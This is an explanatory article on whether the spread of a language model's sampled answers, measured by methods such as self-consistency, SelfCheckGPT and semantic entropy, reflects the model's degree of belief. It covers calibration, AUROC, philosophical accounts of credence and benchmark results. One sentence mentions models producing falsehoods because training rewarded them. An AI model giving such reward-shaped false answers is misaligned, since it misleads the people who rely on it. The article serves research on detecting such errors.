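# Sampling dispersion and semantic entropy as measures of a language model's credence

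## Output distributions, sampling and degrees of belief

Sampling dispersion is how much a language model's answers vary when someone asks it the same question many times. Machine-learning researchers use it to gauge the model's confidence, taking the model to be less sure the more its answers vary. Semantic entropy is one way to quantify this variation. It is partly a statistical and partly a philosophical question whether the variation measures a credence, which is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1.

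*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) gives the example of asking a model "Who directed Fight Club?" in 100 independent trials. If the model answers David Fincher in 95 of them, researchers who use this method infer that it is about 95% confident that Fincher directed the film. If it answers Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, they infer a moderate confidence in Fincher of around 40%.

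How often a language model gives an answer does not by itself establish how strongly it believes that answer. A loaded die that lands on six in 95 of 100 throws is not 95% confident of anything. Whether a language model is more like the die or like a person who is fairly sure of the answer depends on what happens when the model replies and on what a degree of belief is.

### How a model builds a reply

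A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. For every token in its vocabulary, it estimates the probability that the token comes next. These probabilities sum to 1 and form the next-token distribution. The model learns to produce them in training, when developers run it on large amounts of text and adjust its parameters to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The probabilities therefore describe how a text is likely to continue. A high probability for "David" after "Who directed Fight Club?" is first an estimate of which word follows that question, and treating it as a judgment about who directed the film takes a further step.

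To generate a reply, a program draws one token at random, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In Keeling and Street's example, the draw might yield "David". The program appends "David" to the question and runs the model again on the longer text, which gives a new distribution, and the next draw might yield "Fincher". The program repeats these steps until it draws a special token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a preset length (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*).

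Because each token is sampled, an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Each sampled token also affects the distributions of all later tokens. If the first token is "Sofia", the next is likely to be "Coppola", even if "David" had a high probability of being the first token.

The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the question and the tokens before it:

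P(reply | question) = p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Suppose that "David" has probability 0.9 and that "Fincher" has probability 0.98 after "David". The reply "David Fincher" then has probability 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.88. The term output distribution covers both the probabilities of the possible next tokens and the probabilities of the possible replies, which are calculated by multiplying token probabilities.

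Because the probabilities of successive words are multiplied together, a long reply can have a very low probability even when each word is likely. Keeling and Street give the example of 50 words with a probability of 0.8 each, which together have a probability of about 0.000014. That figure does not indicate near-total doubt, because the model could have worded the same content in many ways, and each wording gets only a small share of the total probability. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate this with "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", three strings of tokens with the same meaning.

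The quantity of interest is usually the answer distribution, which gives the probability of each meaning that a model's reply to a question can have. It adds together the probabilities of replies that mean the same thing. For example, if "David Fincher" has probability 0.5, "It was David Fincher" 0.3, "Fincher directed it" 0.15 and "Quentin Tarantino" 0.05, the answer distribution is 0.95 for Fincher and 0.05 for Tarantino. There are too many possible replies to list, but one can estimate the distribution by sampling a hundred replies and counting how many have each meaning. As the sample grows, the observed shares approach the underlying probabilities, provided that the program samples from the distribution as the model computed it. Users can alter that distribution before sampling, most commonly through temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the next-token probabilities.

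### Three routes to a model's confidence

Keeling and Street distinguish three ways researchers try to measure a model's confidence. They can ask the model directly ("How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?") and take a reply of "75%" at face value. If they have access to the model's token probabilities, they can give it the prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and read off the probability of the token "True". They can also ask the original question many times and see how far the answers agree.

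Much the same division appears across the technical literature. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) distinguishes probability-based, consistency-based and verbalized confidence, where "verbalized" is the usual term for confidence that a model states. Xia and colleagues list four families because they separate methods that group answers by meaning from other methods that compare answers. In a medical benchmark, *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, of which 10 use token probabilities, 13 use the consistency of several answers and four use the model's stated confidence.

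These methods can give different results even for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) ran five open models on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a statement of confidence. A probability read from a model therefore always depends on the text before the answer. Sampling has the same dependence, since the draws come from those same probabilities. The 95 Fincher replies came from one wording of the question, and another wording might have yielded 85.

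A major practical advantage of sampling is that it needs no access to the model's internals. The simplest score is the share of samples that match the most frequent answer, so six out of ten gives 0.6. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this score to build training data. Self-consistency takes the most frequent answer as the model's answer and its share as the confidence. Semantic entropy instead groups the samples by meaning and measures the entropy of the resulting distribution. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect arbitrary wrong answers. From here on, the focus is on sampling, and the other two ways of measuring credence are discussed only for comparison.

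### Entropy, calibration and AUROC

Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. If a model has only two possible answers, Fincher and Tarantino, and each has probability 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. It falls to about 0.29 bits when the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and to zero when Fincher has probability 1. The scattered case, with shares of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, has an entropy of about 1.56 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three answers.

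The entropy does not depend on whether the answers are true. If the two names in the 95-to-5 case were swapped, so that the model credited Tarantino in 95 trials out of 100, the entropy would still be 0.29 bits. Researchers have to check answers against the facts to find out whether low entropy goes with correct answers, and they have two main ways of scoring the result.

A confidence score is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers that receive a score of p are correct, so 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be right. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort the answers into bins by score, take the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. The result is called the expected calibration error. For example, if the answers in a bin have an average score of 0.9 but only 75% are correct, the gap is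 0.15. Calibration is a property of scores over a collection of questions. The score on a single question can be neither calibrated nor miscalibrated, because that answer is either right or wrong.

As Lin and colleagues point out, calibration alone doesn't make confidence scores useful. If a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly and every answer is given a score of 0.6, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

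AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, which this constant score cannot do. It is the chance that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one. Guessing would get 0.5, and perfect separation gets 1. If two right answers have confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The constant score of 0.6 ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

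AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all four scores changes the calibration but leaves the AUROC at 0.75. This makes AUROC the natural measure for entropy, which is not a probability of being correct and can exceed 1. When Kim and Kang changed the text before the answer, the AUROC of the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of the stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Rescaling the scores could not have caused that rise, so the new context must have reordered the answers. It also reversed which of the two signals looked better on average.

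A score can do well on both measures, and so be useful, without being anyone's degree of belief. A teacher who knows that a pupil gets 90% of arithmetic questions and 50% of history questions right can attach 0.9 and 0.5 to the pupil's answers. Those figures will be calibrated and will separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance, however confident the pupil was in each answer.

### Two readings of credence

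The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability: the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, an agent's degree of confidence, and a physical probability that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, such as the chance that a radium atom decays. The 95% in the Fincher example is closest to a physical probability, since it is the rate at which a certain process emits a certain name. Saying that the model is 95% confident treats that rate as a degree of confidence, or credence. Philosophers and economists have given two quite different accounts of what a credence is.

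On the behaviourist reading, a credence is a number that an observer derives from an agent's choices. In the simplest version, the choices are bets, and an agent's credence in a proposition is the price at which the agent would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.95 that Fincher directed Fight Club would regard 95 cents as the fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if he did.

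Money is a poor unit for this purpose, because a dollar means more to a pauper than to a billionaire. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, found a way round the problem in 1926 by extracting both credences and values from preferences. He began with a proposition that the agent does not care about in itself, such as the result of a coin toss. If the agent prefers prize A to prize B, but is indifferent between "A if heads, B if tails" and the same gamble with the prizes swapped, then the agent's credence in heads is 1/2. Even gambles of this kind let Ramsey build a scale of value, or utility, u. Now suppose that the agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if it is not. The agent's credence in X must then be

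P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

If the agent values B at 10 units, C at 0 and A at 9.5, its credence is 0.95. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a more general result. If an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z), then there is exactly one set of credences with which the agent counts as maximising expected utility.

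The approach also yields a standard that credences should meet. An agent whose credence is 0.6 that Fincher directed the film and also 0.6 that he did not will pay 0.60 for a bet on each, or 1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets will pay out 1, so the agent is certain to lose 0.20. Defenders of this "Dutch book" argument conclude that rational credences must obey the laws of probability.

Ramsey is hard to classify simply as a behaviourist. His 1926 essay treats probability as a measurement of belief as a basis for action, which is still a psychological idea. In *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), he replaced this with a condition of consistency on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. Savage's theorem is also compatible with both behaviourist and non-behaviourist readings. A behaviourist reading adds the claim that a credence is nothing more than the number derived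 from the choices.

The mentalist reading denies this. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe mentalism as the view that beliefs and preferences are as real as electrons, which nobody observes directly either. On this view, a credence is a state of the agent that, together with the agent's desires, helps to cause what the agent does. Choices are evidence for that state rather than what it consists of, just as old pots and pans are evidence for how an ancient society lived.

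The two readings differ over an imaginary monk who has beliefs but no preferences or desires. A mentalist can attribute a full set of credences to the monk, but a behaviourist has no choices from which to derive them. The behaviourist may reply that such a monk is harder to imagine than it seems, since even he would presumably prefer truth to falsehood. According to Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, philosophers typically adopt the mentalist reading and economists the behaviourist one. Okasha thinks the mentalist reading is better for describing how agents behave, but that advice on how they ought to choose requires the behaviourist one.

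Behaviourist and mentalist readings of credence call for different evidence about a language model. A behaviourist would look for consistent choices, such as bets accepted and refused at various prices, and a hundred replies to "Who directed Fight Club?" contain no such choices. Keeling and Street take this as a sign that researchers who attribute credences to models must mean them in the mentalist sense, since the researchers offer answer frequencies as evidence and hope to learn something about the model's internal processing. They add that the researchers have in mind the same kind of state that people have, even if it is realised in silicon rather than neurons. On that reading, the claim about Fincher requires a state inside the model that concerns the proposition that Fincher directed Fight Club, has a strength of about 0.95, and helps to explain why his name came up in 95 of the 100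 trials.

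## How sampled answers are turned into a confidence score

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" ten times, and five of the replies are "Paris", four are "It's Paris" and one is "London". Turning these replies into a confidence score requires deciding which ones count as the same answer and then computing a number from the result. In 2022 and 2023, researchers published three methods for doing this, called self-consistency, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. In all three, the model under test writes the replies and a program calculates the score. In most versions, a second language model decides which replies agree.

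### Counting final answers

Self-consistency began as a way to make models more accurate, and only later became a by-product measure of confidence. In 2022, researchers often had models solve arithmetic problems by chain-of-thought prompting, which means showing the model a few worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. They usually took the most probable token at every step, which gave one chain of reasoning per problem. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled many chains per problem and chose the most common final answer.

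The model receives a question, preceded by eight worked examples if the question is arithmetic. It then writes 40 replies, each containing some reasoning and ending with "The answer is" and an answer. A program extracts only the answer from each reply, counts how often each answer occurs and returns the most frequent one, without using a second model.

In one test problem, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. When PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, took the most probable token each time, it overlooked the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different routes: one subtracted 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. The method relies on different lines of reasoning leading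 to the same correct answer, while faulty ones tend to go wrong in different ways and give different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Wang and colleagues also found that the share of chains agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. They proposed treating a low share as a sign of low confidence, and later researchers adopted the share as their confidence score.

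They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave its chain. With the probabilities adjusted for length, the weighted vote was right 74.1% of the time, no better than simple counting, because PaLM gave nearly the same adjusted probability to every chain, sound or faulty. On these problems, the probability of any single chain therefore added almost no useful information beyond the number of chains that reached each answer.

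Counting works only if the program can detect when two answers are the same. The fixed ending solves this problem for numbers and multiple-choice options, but it would not help with the ten replies about France. A program that required exact matches would count five replies of "Paris" and report a confidence of 50%. If it counted "It's Paris" as the same answer, the confidence would be 90%. Wang and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of answers, but suggested that it could be extended to free text given a good test of whether two replies agree.

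### Checking a passage against fresh samples

A biography has no final answer to extract. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) sought a way to detect false sentences in such passages using only the model's text output. They reasoned that if a model has learned about a person, separately sampled biographies of that person will repeat the same facts, whereas invented facts will differ between samples.

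The model first writes a main passage, without random sampling, and then 20 more passages by sampling from the same prompt. An outside tool compares each sentence of the main passage with each of the 20 samples, and a program combines the comparisons into a score for the sentence. In most versions the score runs from 0 (consistent with the samples) to 1 (inconsistent). Manakul and colleagues tried five tools:

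- A word count finds the word in the sentence that is rarest in the samples. This is the only version without a second neural network, and its score has no upper limit.
- A small language model, RoBERTa, measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample.
- One set of models writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another model answers them from the main passage and again from each sample, and the program counts the mismatches.
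- A natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model trained to tell whether one text entails or contradicts another, estimates how likely it is that each sample contradicts the sentence.
- A large language model receives a sample and the sentence, with the question whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the score is the average.

In the French example, the last of these tools would classify nine of the ten replies as supporting "Paris". The score would be 0.1, which is one minus the share of replies that support it.

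To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. The researchers reported the area under the precision-recall curve instead of the AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that get flagged. Guessing scores the proportion of false sentences, which here is 73 out of 100. The version that prompts a large language model scored 93.4, the NLI classifier 92.5 and the word count 85.6. The best score computed from GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 87.5. Because guessing already scores 73, a result of 93.4 is much less impressive than an AUROC of 0.934 would be.

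A further experiment checked sentences against the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of GPT-3's 20 fresh passages. This made almost no difference to finding false sentences in general, with the large language model scoring 93.6 using the article and 93.4 using the samples. The article helped more on the harder task of finding seriously false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, where it raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3. So when a passage mixed fact and fabrication, agreement with GPT-3's own samples was a distinctly worse guide than agreement with a reliable text.

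SelfCheckGPT scores sentences that the model has already written. It does not list the alternatives or their frequencies, so it does not produce an answer distribution.

### Grouping replies by meaning

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, went back to short questions and set out to measure the spread of the whole answer distribution. Their starting point was that the entropy of the strings exaggerates a model's uncertainty. With natural logarithms, which give the entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), the ten replies about France yield

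H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94

This figure would be the same if the four replies "It's Paris" had been "Rome". The model would then be giving three different answers, but here most of the spread comes from wording. Semantic entropy removes the spread due to wording in three steps.

1. **Generation.** The model under test answers the question several times.
2. **Clustering.** A program sorts the replies into groups with the same meaning, using a second model to compare them.
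3. **Entropy estimation.** The program works out the probability of each group and takes the entropy of those probabilities.

The clustering step needs an equivalence relation to decide which replies count as the same. The relation must be reflexive (every reply matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A) and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C), so that every reply belongs to exactly one group. Kuhn and colleagues used bidirectional entailment, which treats two replies as having the same meaning if each follows from the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. As a reply to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris", and the full sentence entails it in return.

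A classifier called DeBERTa, trained on pairs of sentences, makes these comparisons. It receives the question with one reply attached, followed by the question with another reply attached, and labels the pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The program then swaps the replies and runs the classifier again. The replies go into the same group only if the label is entailment both times.

In the French example, the first "Paris" starts a group. The other four match it and join, as do the four replies "It's Paris". "London" does not match and starts a group of its own. Because the relation is transitive, the program needs to compare a new reply with only one member of each existing group. If "London" comes last, nine comparisons are enough, instead of the 45 that it would take to compare every reply with every other. The groups have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, so

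H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33

The original version calculates each group's probability from the model's token probabilities, added up over the sampled replies in the group. The calculation above uses a simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, which uses each group's share of the replies instead and so works on models that return only text. Both versions give one number for the whole question, such as the entropy of 0.33 above, whereas a credence applies to a particular answer, as the majority share of 90% does to "Paris".

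Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT models with 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. These are open base models, trained only to predict text. The models answered about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA without access to any source, and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer. With ten replies per question, semantic entropy for the largest model had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

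Much of that performance on TriviaQA came from the grouping alone. The replies fell into 3.9 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the groups, without using any probabilities, gave an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA, the count had an AUROC of 0.66, much worse than the entropy. The model answered 82% of those questions correctly and its replies rarely fell into more than two groups, so the count varied little from question to question.

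### Confabulations

Farquhar and colleagues extended the method in 2024 and narrowed the claim about what it detects. They use it to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. "Hallucination" is a broader term that people use for almost any false output from a language model. In their example, a model is asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, it sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D.

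The definition excludes several other kinds of error. A model may repeat a common misconception from its training data, make the same reasoning mistake every time, or produce falsehoods because training rewarded them. These errors can recur in every sample, in which case semantic entropy will be low. A low score therefore means that the answer is not arbitrary, though the answer may still be false.

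The main experiment covered six instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 400 questions from each of five sets, on trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and elementary maths, giving 30 combinations of model and task. The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question, the model wrote one answer at a low temperature, and GPT-4 marked it right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. The model then wrote ten more answers at a higher temperature, and GPT-3.5 judged which of them entailed one another so that they could be grouped.

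Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. The figure was stable across model families and sizes, between 0.78 and 0.81. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with three alternatives:

- Naive entropy, computed from the probabilities of the replies without grouping them by meaning, scored 0.691.
- P(True), the probability of "True" after a true-or-false prompt, scored 0.698. In this version the prompt also included the model's sampled answers and some solved examples.
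- A classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations scored 0.687, and did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions.

Semantic entropy and naive entropy use the same kind of samples and differ mainly in the grouping, so the gap of about 0.10 is a fair estimate of what the grouping adds. GPT-3.5, rather than the LLaMA or Falcon model being tested, decided which replies were equivalent. This doesn't undermine semantic entropy as an error detector, but it complicates the idea that the score directly measures the tested model's state of mind, because a different judge of equivalence could produce a different score from the same replies.

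Nobody had labelled which wrong answers were confabulations, so the experiment measured how well entropy predicts errors of every kind. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard 0.790 as a lower bound on its ability to detect confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, since the trained classifier can detect other kinds of error and still did worse. This second inference is loose, because the classifier was a simple one, fitted to 400 examples per set, and may have done worse for reasons unrelated to the mix of errors. The result does show that a large proportion of these models' wrong answers changed from sample to sample.

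### Passages that make many claims

Semantic entropy suits replies that make a single claim. Two biographies of the same person may agree on some points, disagree on others and leave out different things, so they cannot be classed simply as having the same meaning or different meanings. Resampling one sentence at a time does not help much, since one version may describe the person's family and the next the person's career. This difference may reflect only the order in which the model presents the facts.

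Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by turning each claim into a question. They chose 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and had GPT-4 write their biographies.

1. GPT-4, in a separate call, listed the factual claims in each biography. There were 150 in all, and the researchers found by hand that 45 were false.
2. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions to which the claim might be the answer.
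3. GPT-4 answered every question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. DeBERTa compared the three answers with one another and with the original claim, under a looser standard of equivalence than full bidirectional entailment. A program computed the entropy of the resulting groups and averaged it over the six questions.

The researchers therefore used GPT-4 for several steps besides testing it, but did the comparison and the arithmetic without it. GPT-4 often declined to answer, so they also added a hand-written rule that set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Without the rule, three matching refusals would have counted as agreement.

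In this test, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and using a form of P(True) based on ten sampled "yes" or "no" verdicts. But when the researchers discarded the most suspect fifth of the claims, those kept using P(True) were slightly more accurate than those kept using semantic entropy. The test was also small, with 45 false claims from one model. Farquhar and colleagues report that the main source of error was writing the questions, which sometimes missed the point of the claim.

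Asking questions about the facts fixes a weakness of SelfCheckGPT. A true but minor fact may be missing from all 20 fresh passages. A model asked whether each passage supports the sentence stating that fact should then answer "no" every time, and the sentence will look invented. A direct question requires the sampled answers to address the fact.

### Rankings in later comparisons

The first experiments used models that are now outdated, and many rival scores have appeared since. Published rankings of these scores are hard to compare because they use different metrics. Xia and colleagues used AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve in their 2025 survey. This curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a system withholds more of the doubtful ones. The area under it rises with both the model's overall accuracy and the quality of the score.

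*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 methods by their average performance on seven metrics, three of which measure calibration. When the models answered without writing out any reasoning, two scores called EigV and Deg ranked highest. Both treat the replies as points in a network and measure how closely similarity links them, without sorting them into groups. Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage in such a ranking, because an entropy has to be rescaled before its calibration error can be computed.

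The AUROC figures allow a fairer comparison. These are the results on TriviaQA for four small open models, with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| EigV | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.815 | 0.836 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.650 | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.833 |
| Probability of the whole reply | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
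| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |

Among the 16 methods in this part of the study, semantic entropy ranked fifth on three of the models and tenth on Qwen3-4B. It was level with EigV on the Qwen models and two to five points behind it on the Llama models. The sampling-based scores were much steadier than the other two. P(True) was the best method on Qwen3-4B but no better than guessing on Llama-3.2-3B. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues observed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. It did so again within the Qwen family, but not within the Llama family.

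The task matters at least as much as the choice of score. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.55 on the four models, about the same as guessing. On GSM8K, its AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was 0.46 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.74 when it wrote out its reasoning first, as in self-consistency. EigV's AUROC rose from 0.46 to 0.88 with the same change.

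Ou and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model that they could access only through an interface that returned text. They left out semantic entropy because they classed it as needing token probabilities, although the discrete version would have worked. The sampling scores they did run performed poorly on trivia, where EigV had an AUROC of 0.57 and SelfCheckGPT 0.48. EigV reached 0.68 on GSM8K. Sampling scores may therefore not reach an AUROC of about 0.8 on trivia with a stronger model, as they did in the founding experiments.

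### What the scores cost to run

Sampling scores require no training, but the model has to answer every question several times. Ou and colleagues rate the computation needed for semantic entropy as medium, between scores that need a single run and those that require training a model. According to Xia and colleagues, the number of runs accounts for most of the computation, because a classifier that compares replies uses far less than a large language model that writes them. Kuhn and colleagues likewise say that the classifier DeBERTa compares a pair of replies in less time than their largest model needed to generate one token.

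A modest number of samples can be enough. Wang and colleagues used 40 chains in their main experiments but found that five or ten bring most of the gain in accuracy. Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 replies are often enough for a good estimate of uncertainty. Cutting SelfCheckGPT's samples from 20 to four lowered the correlation between its whole-passage scores and the human ratings only from 0.78 to 0.76.

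Using a large language model to compare answers can take many calls. If ten replies all differ in meaning, comparing the 45 pairs in both directions can take up to 90 calls to a model such as GPT-3.5. Long texts can take even more. The passages in the SelfCheckGPT experiment averaged eight sentences, so checking each sentence against 20 samples took about 160 calls per passage. Manakul and colleagues suggest the NLI classifier as the more practical choice, since it was nearly as accurate. In the biography test, asking six questions and sampling three answers to each required 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 per biography.

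## What sampling takes from the model and what it adds

Sampling is unnecessary when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, because the network computes the whole answer distribution in one run and a program with access to the token probabilities can read it. If the answer is longer, or the model reasons before it answers, no single run gives the distribution, so researchers have to estimate it. Whether sampling recovers something the model has already computed therefore depends partly on the form of the answer.

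### Answers of one token

Suppose that a model gives the token "A" a probability of 0.7 and the token "B" a probability of 0.3 after a multiple-choice question. The probability of answer A is then

P(A | question) = p("A" | question) = 0.7

If several tokens express the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", their probabilities are added. *Compared to What?* (2026) notes that these probabilities are deterministic for a fixed prompt, so they contain no sampling noise.

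Sampling adds randomness from outside the network after the model has produced a probability distribution. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) separates this distribution from the sampling function, which takes the distribution and a random number between 0 and 1 and returns a token. In the example, the function could return "A" for any number up to 0.7 and "B" for any higher one.

Ten draws would therefore give only a rough estimate of a probability that the network has already computed exactly, so in this case sampling adds only noise. The standard error of a share estimated from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.7 that is about 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.14 with ten, so a researcher who samples ten answers could easily see A six or eight times.

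### Longer answers and chains of reasoning

For a longer answer, the probability of a meaning is a sum over all the replies that express it:

P(meaning | question) = Σ p(token 1 | question) × p(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

where Σ runs over every reply with that meaning. Kuhn and colleagues use this formula and explain why nobody can compute it in full: the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

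The network does part of the addition, because the probability of a first token equals the combined probability of all the replies that begin with it. If every reply to "Who directed Fight Club?" opened with a name, the first run would nearly give the answer distribution. But in a reply that opens with "The film was directed by", the name comes later, and the probability of "The" doesn't indicate which name it will be.

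Reasoning puts the choice off much further, and adds a second sum:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(chain | question) × P(answer | question, chain)

where Σ runs over every chain of reasoning that the model might write. Take the problem about Henry's bike trip, where the right answer is 25. Suppose that 60% of the chains take account of the last 15 miles and then lead to 25 with probability 0.95, while the other 40% overlook those miles and lead to 25 with probability 0.1. The overall probability of 25 is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.61. Yet the figure 0.61 need not occur anywhere in the network. By the end of a sound chain the model gives 25 a probability of 0.95, and by the end of a faulty one 0.1.

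The model determines the sum even if it does not represent it, just as the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win without containing the answer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, describe how the network's hidden states (the vectors that pass from layer to layer) fix the token probabilities, which then fix the distribution over meanings once someone has supplied a rule for when two replies mean the same. Only that rule comes from outside the model.

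Liang and colleagues also measured how much a network's internal data adds to the samples by training small classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct. One classifier received only features based on comparing the meanings of the main answer and 20 sampled answers. The others also received data from a single run of the model over the main answer. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.871 with the samples alone, 0.884 with token probabilities added, and 0.908 with both token probabilities and hidden states. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, the same additions raised it only from 0.796 to 0.807. Sampled answers carry most of the information about correctness that such classifiers can extract. But every classifier received the samples, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden states could replace them, and therefore whether the network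 holds something like the answer distribution before it replies.

An estimate from samples can also miss answers altogether. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten replies. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, allow for this by tracking the total probability of the replies their program did not generate. If the generated replies account for 0.85 of the total, any meaning could gain up to the remaining 0.15, so they add 0.15 to each meaning's upper bound.

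When a model reasons at length, such bookkeeping is infeasible and the number of samples matters a good deal. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the average AUROC of self-consistency for three open reasoning models on psychology questions: 0.633 with two runs per question, 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight. Two runs give a very coarse score because they can only agree or disagree.

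### Temperature, top-p and top-k

So far the samples have come from the probabilities as the network computes them, but users can change those probabilities before any token is drawn. The network first computes a score for each token, called a logit, which may be positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the logits x₁, x₂ and so on into probabilities, using the temperature T:

p(token k) = exp(xₖ / T) / (exp(x₁ / T) + exp(x₂ / T) + …)

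Sampling at temperature T is equivalent to raising each temperature-1 probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At temperature 0.5, this squares probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to give 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. At temperature 2, it takes square roots instead.

| Temperature | Answer A | Answer B | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
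| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding. At very high temperatures, every token in the vocabulary becomes almost equally likely.

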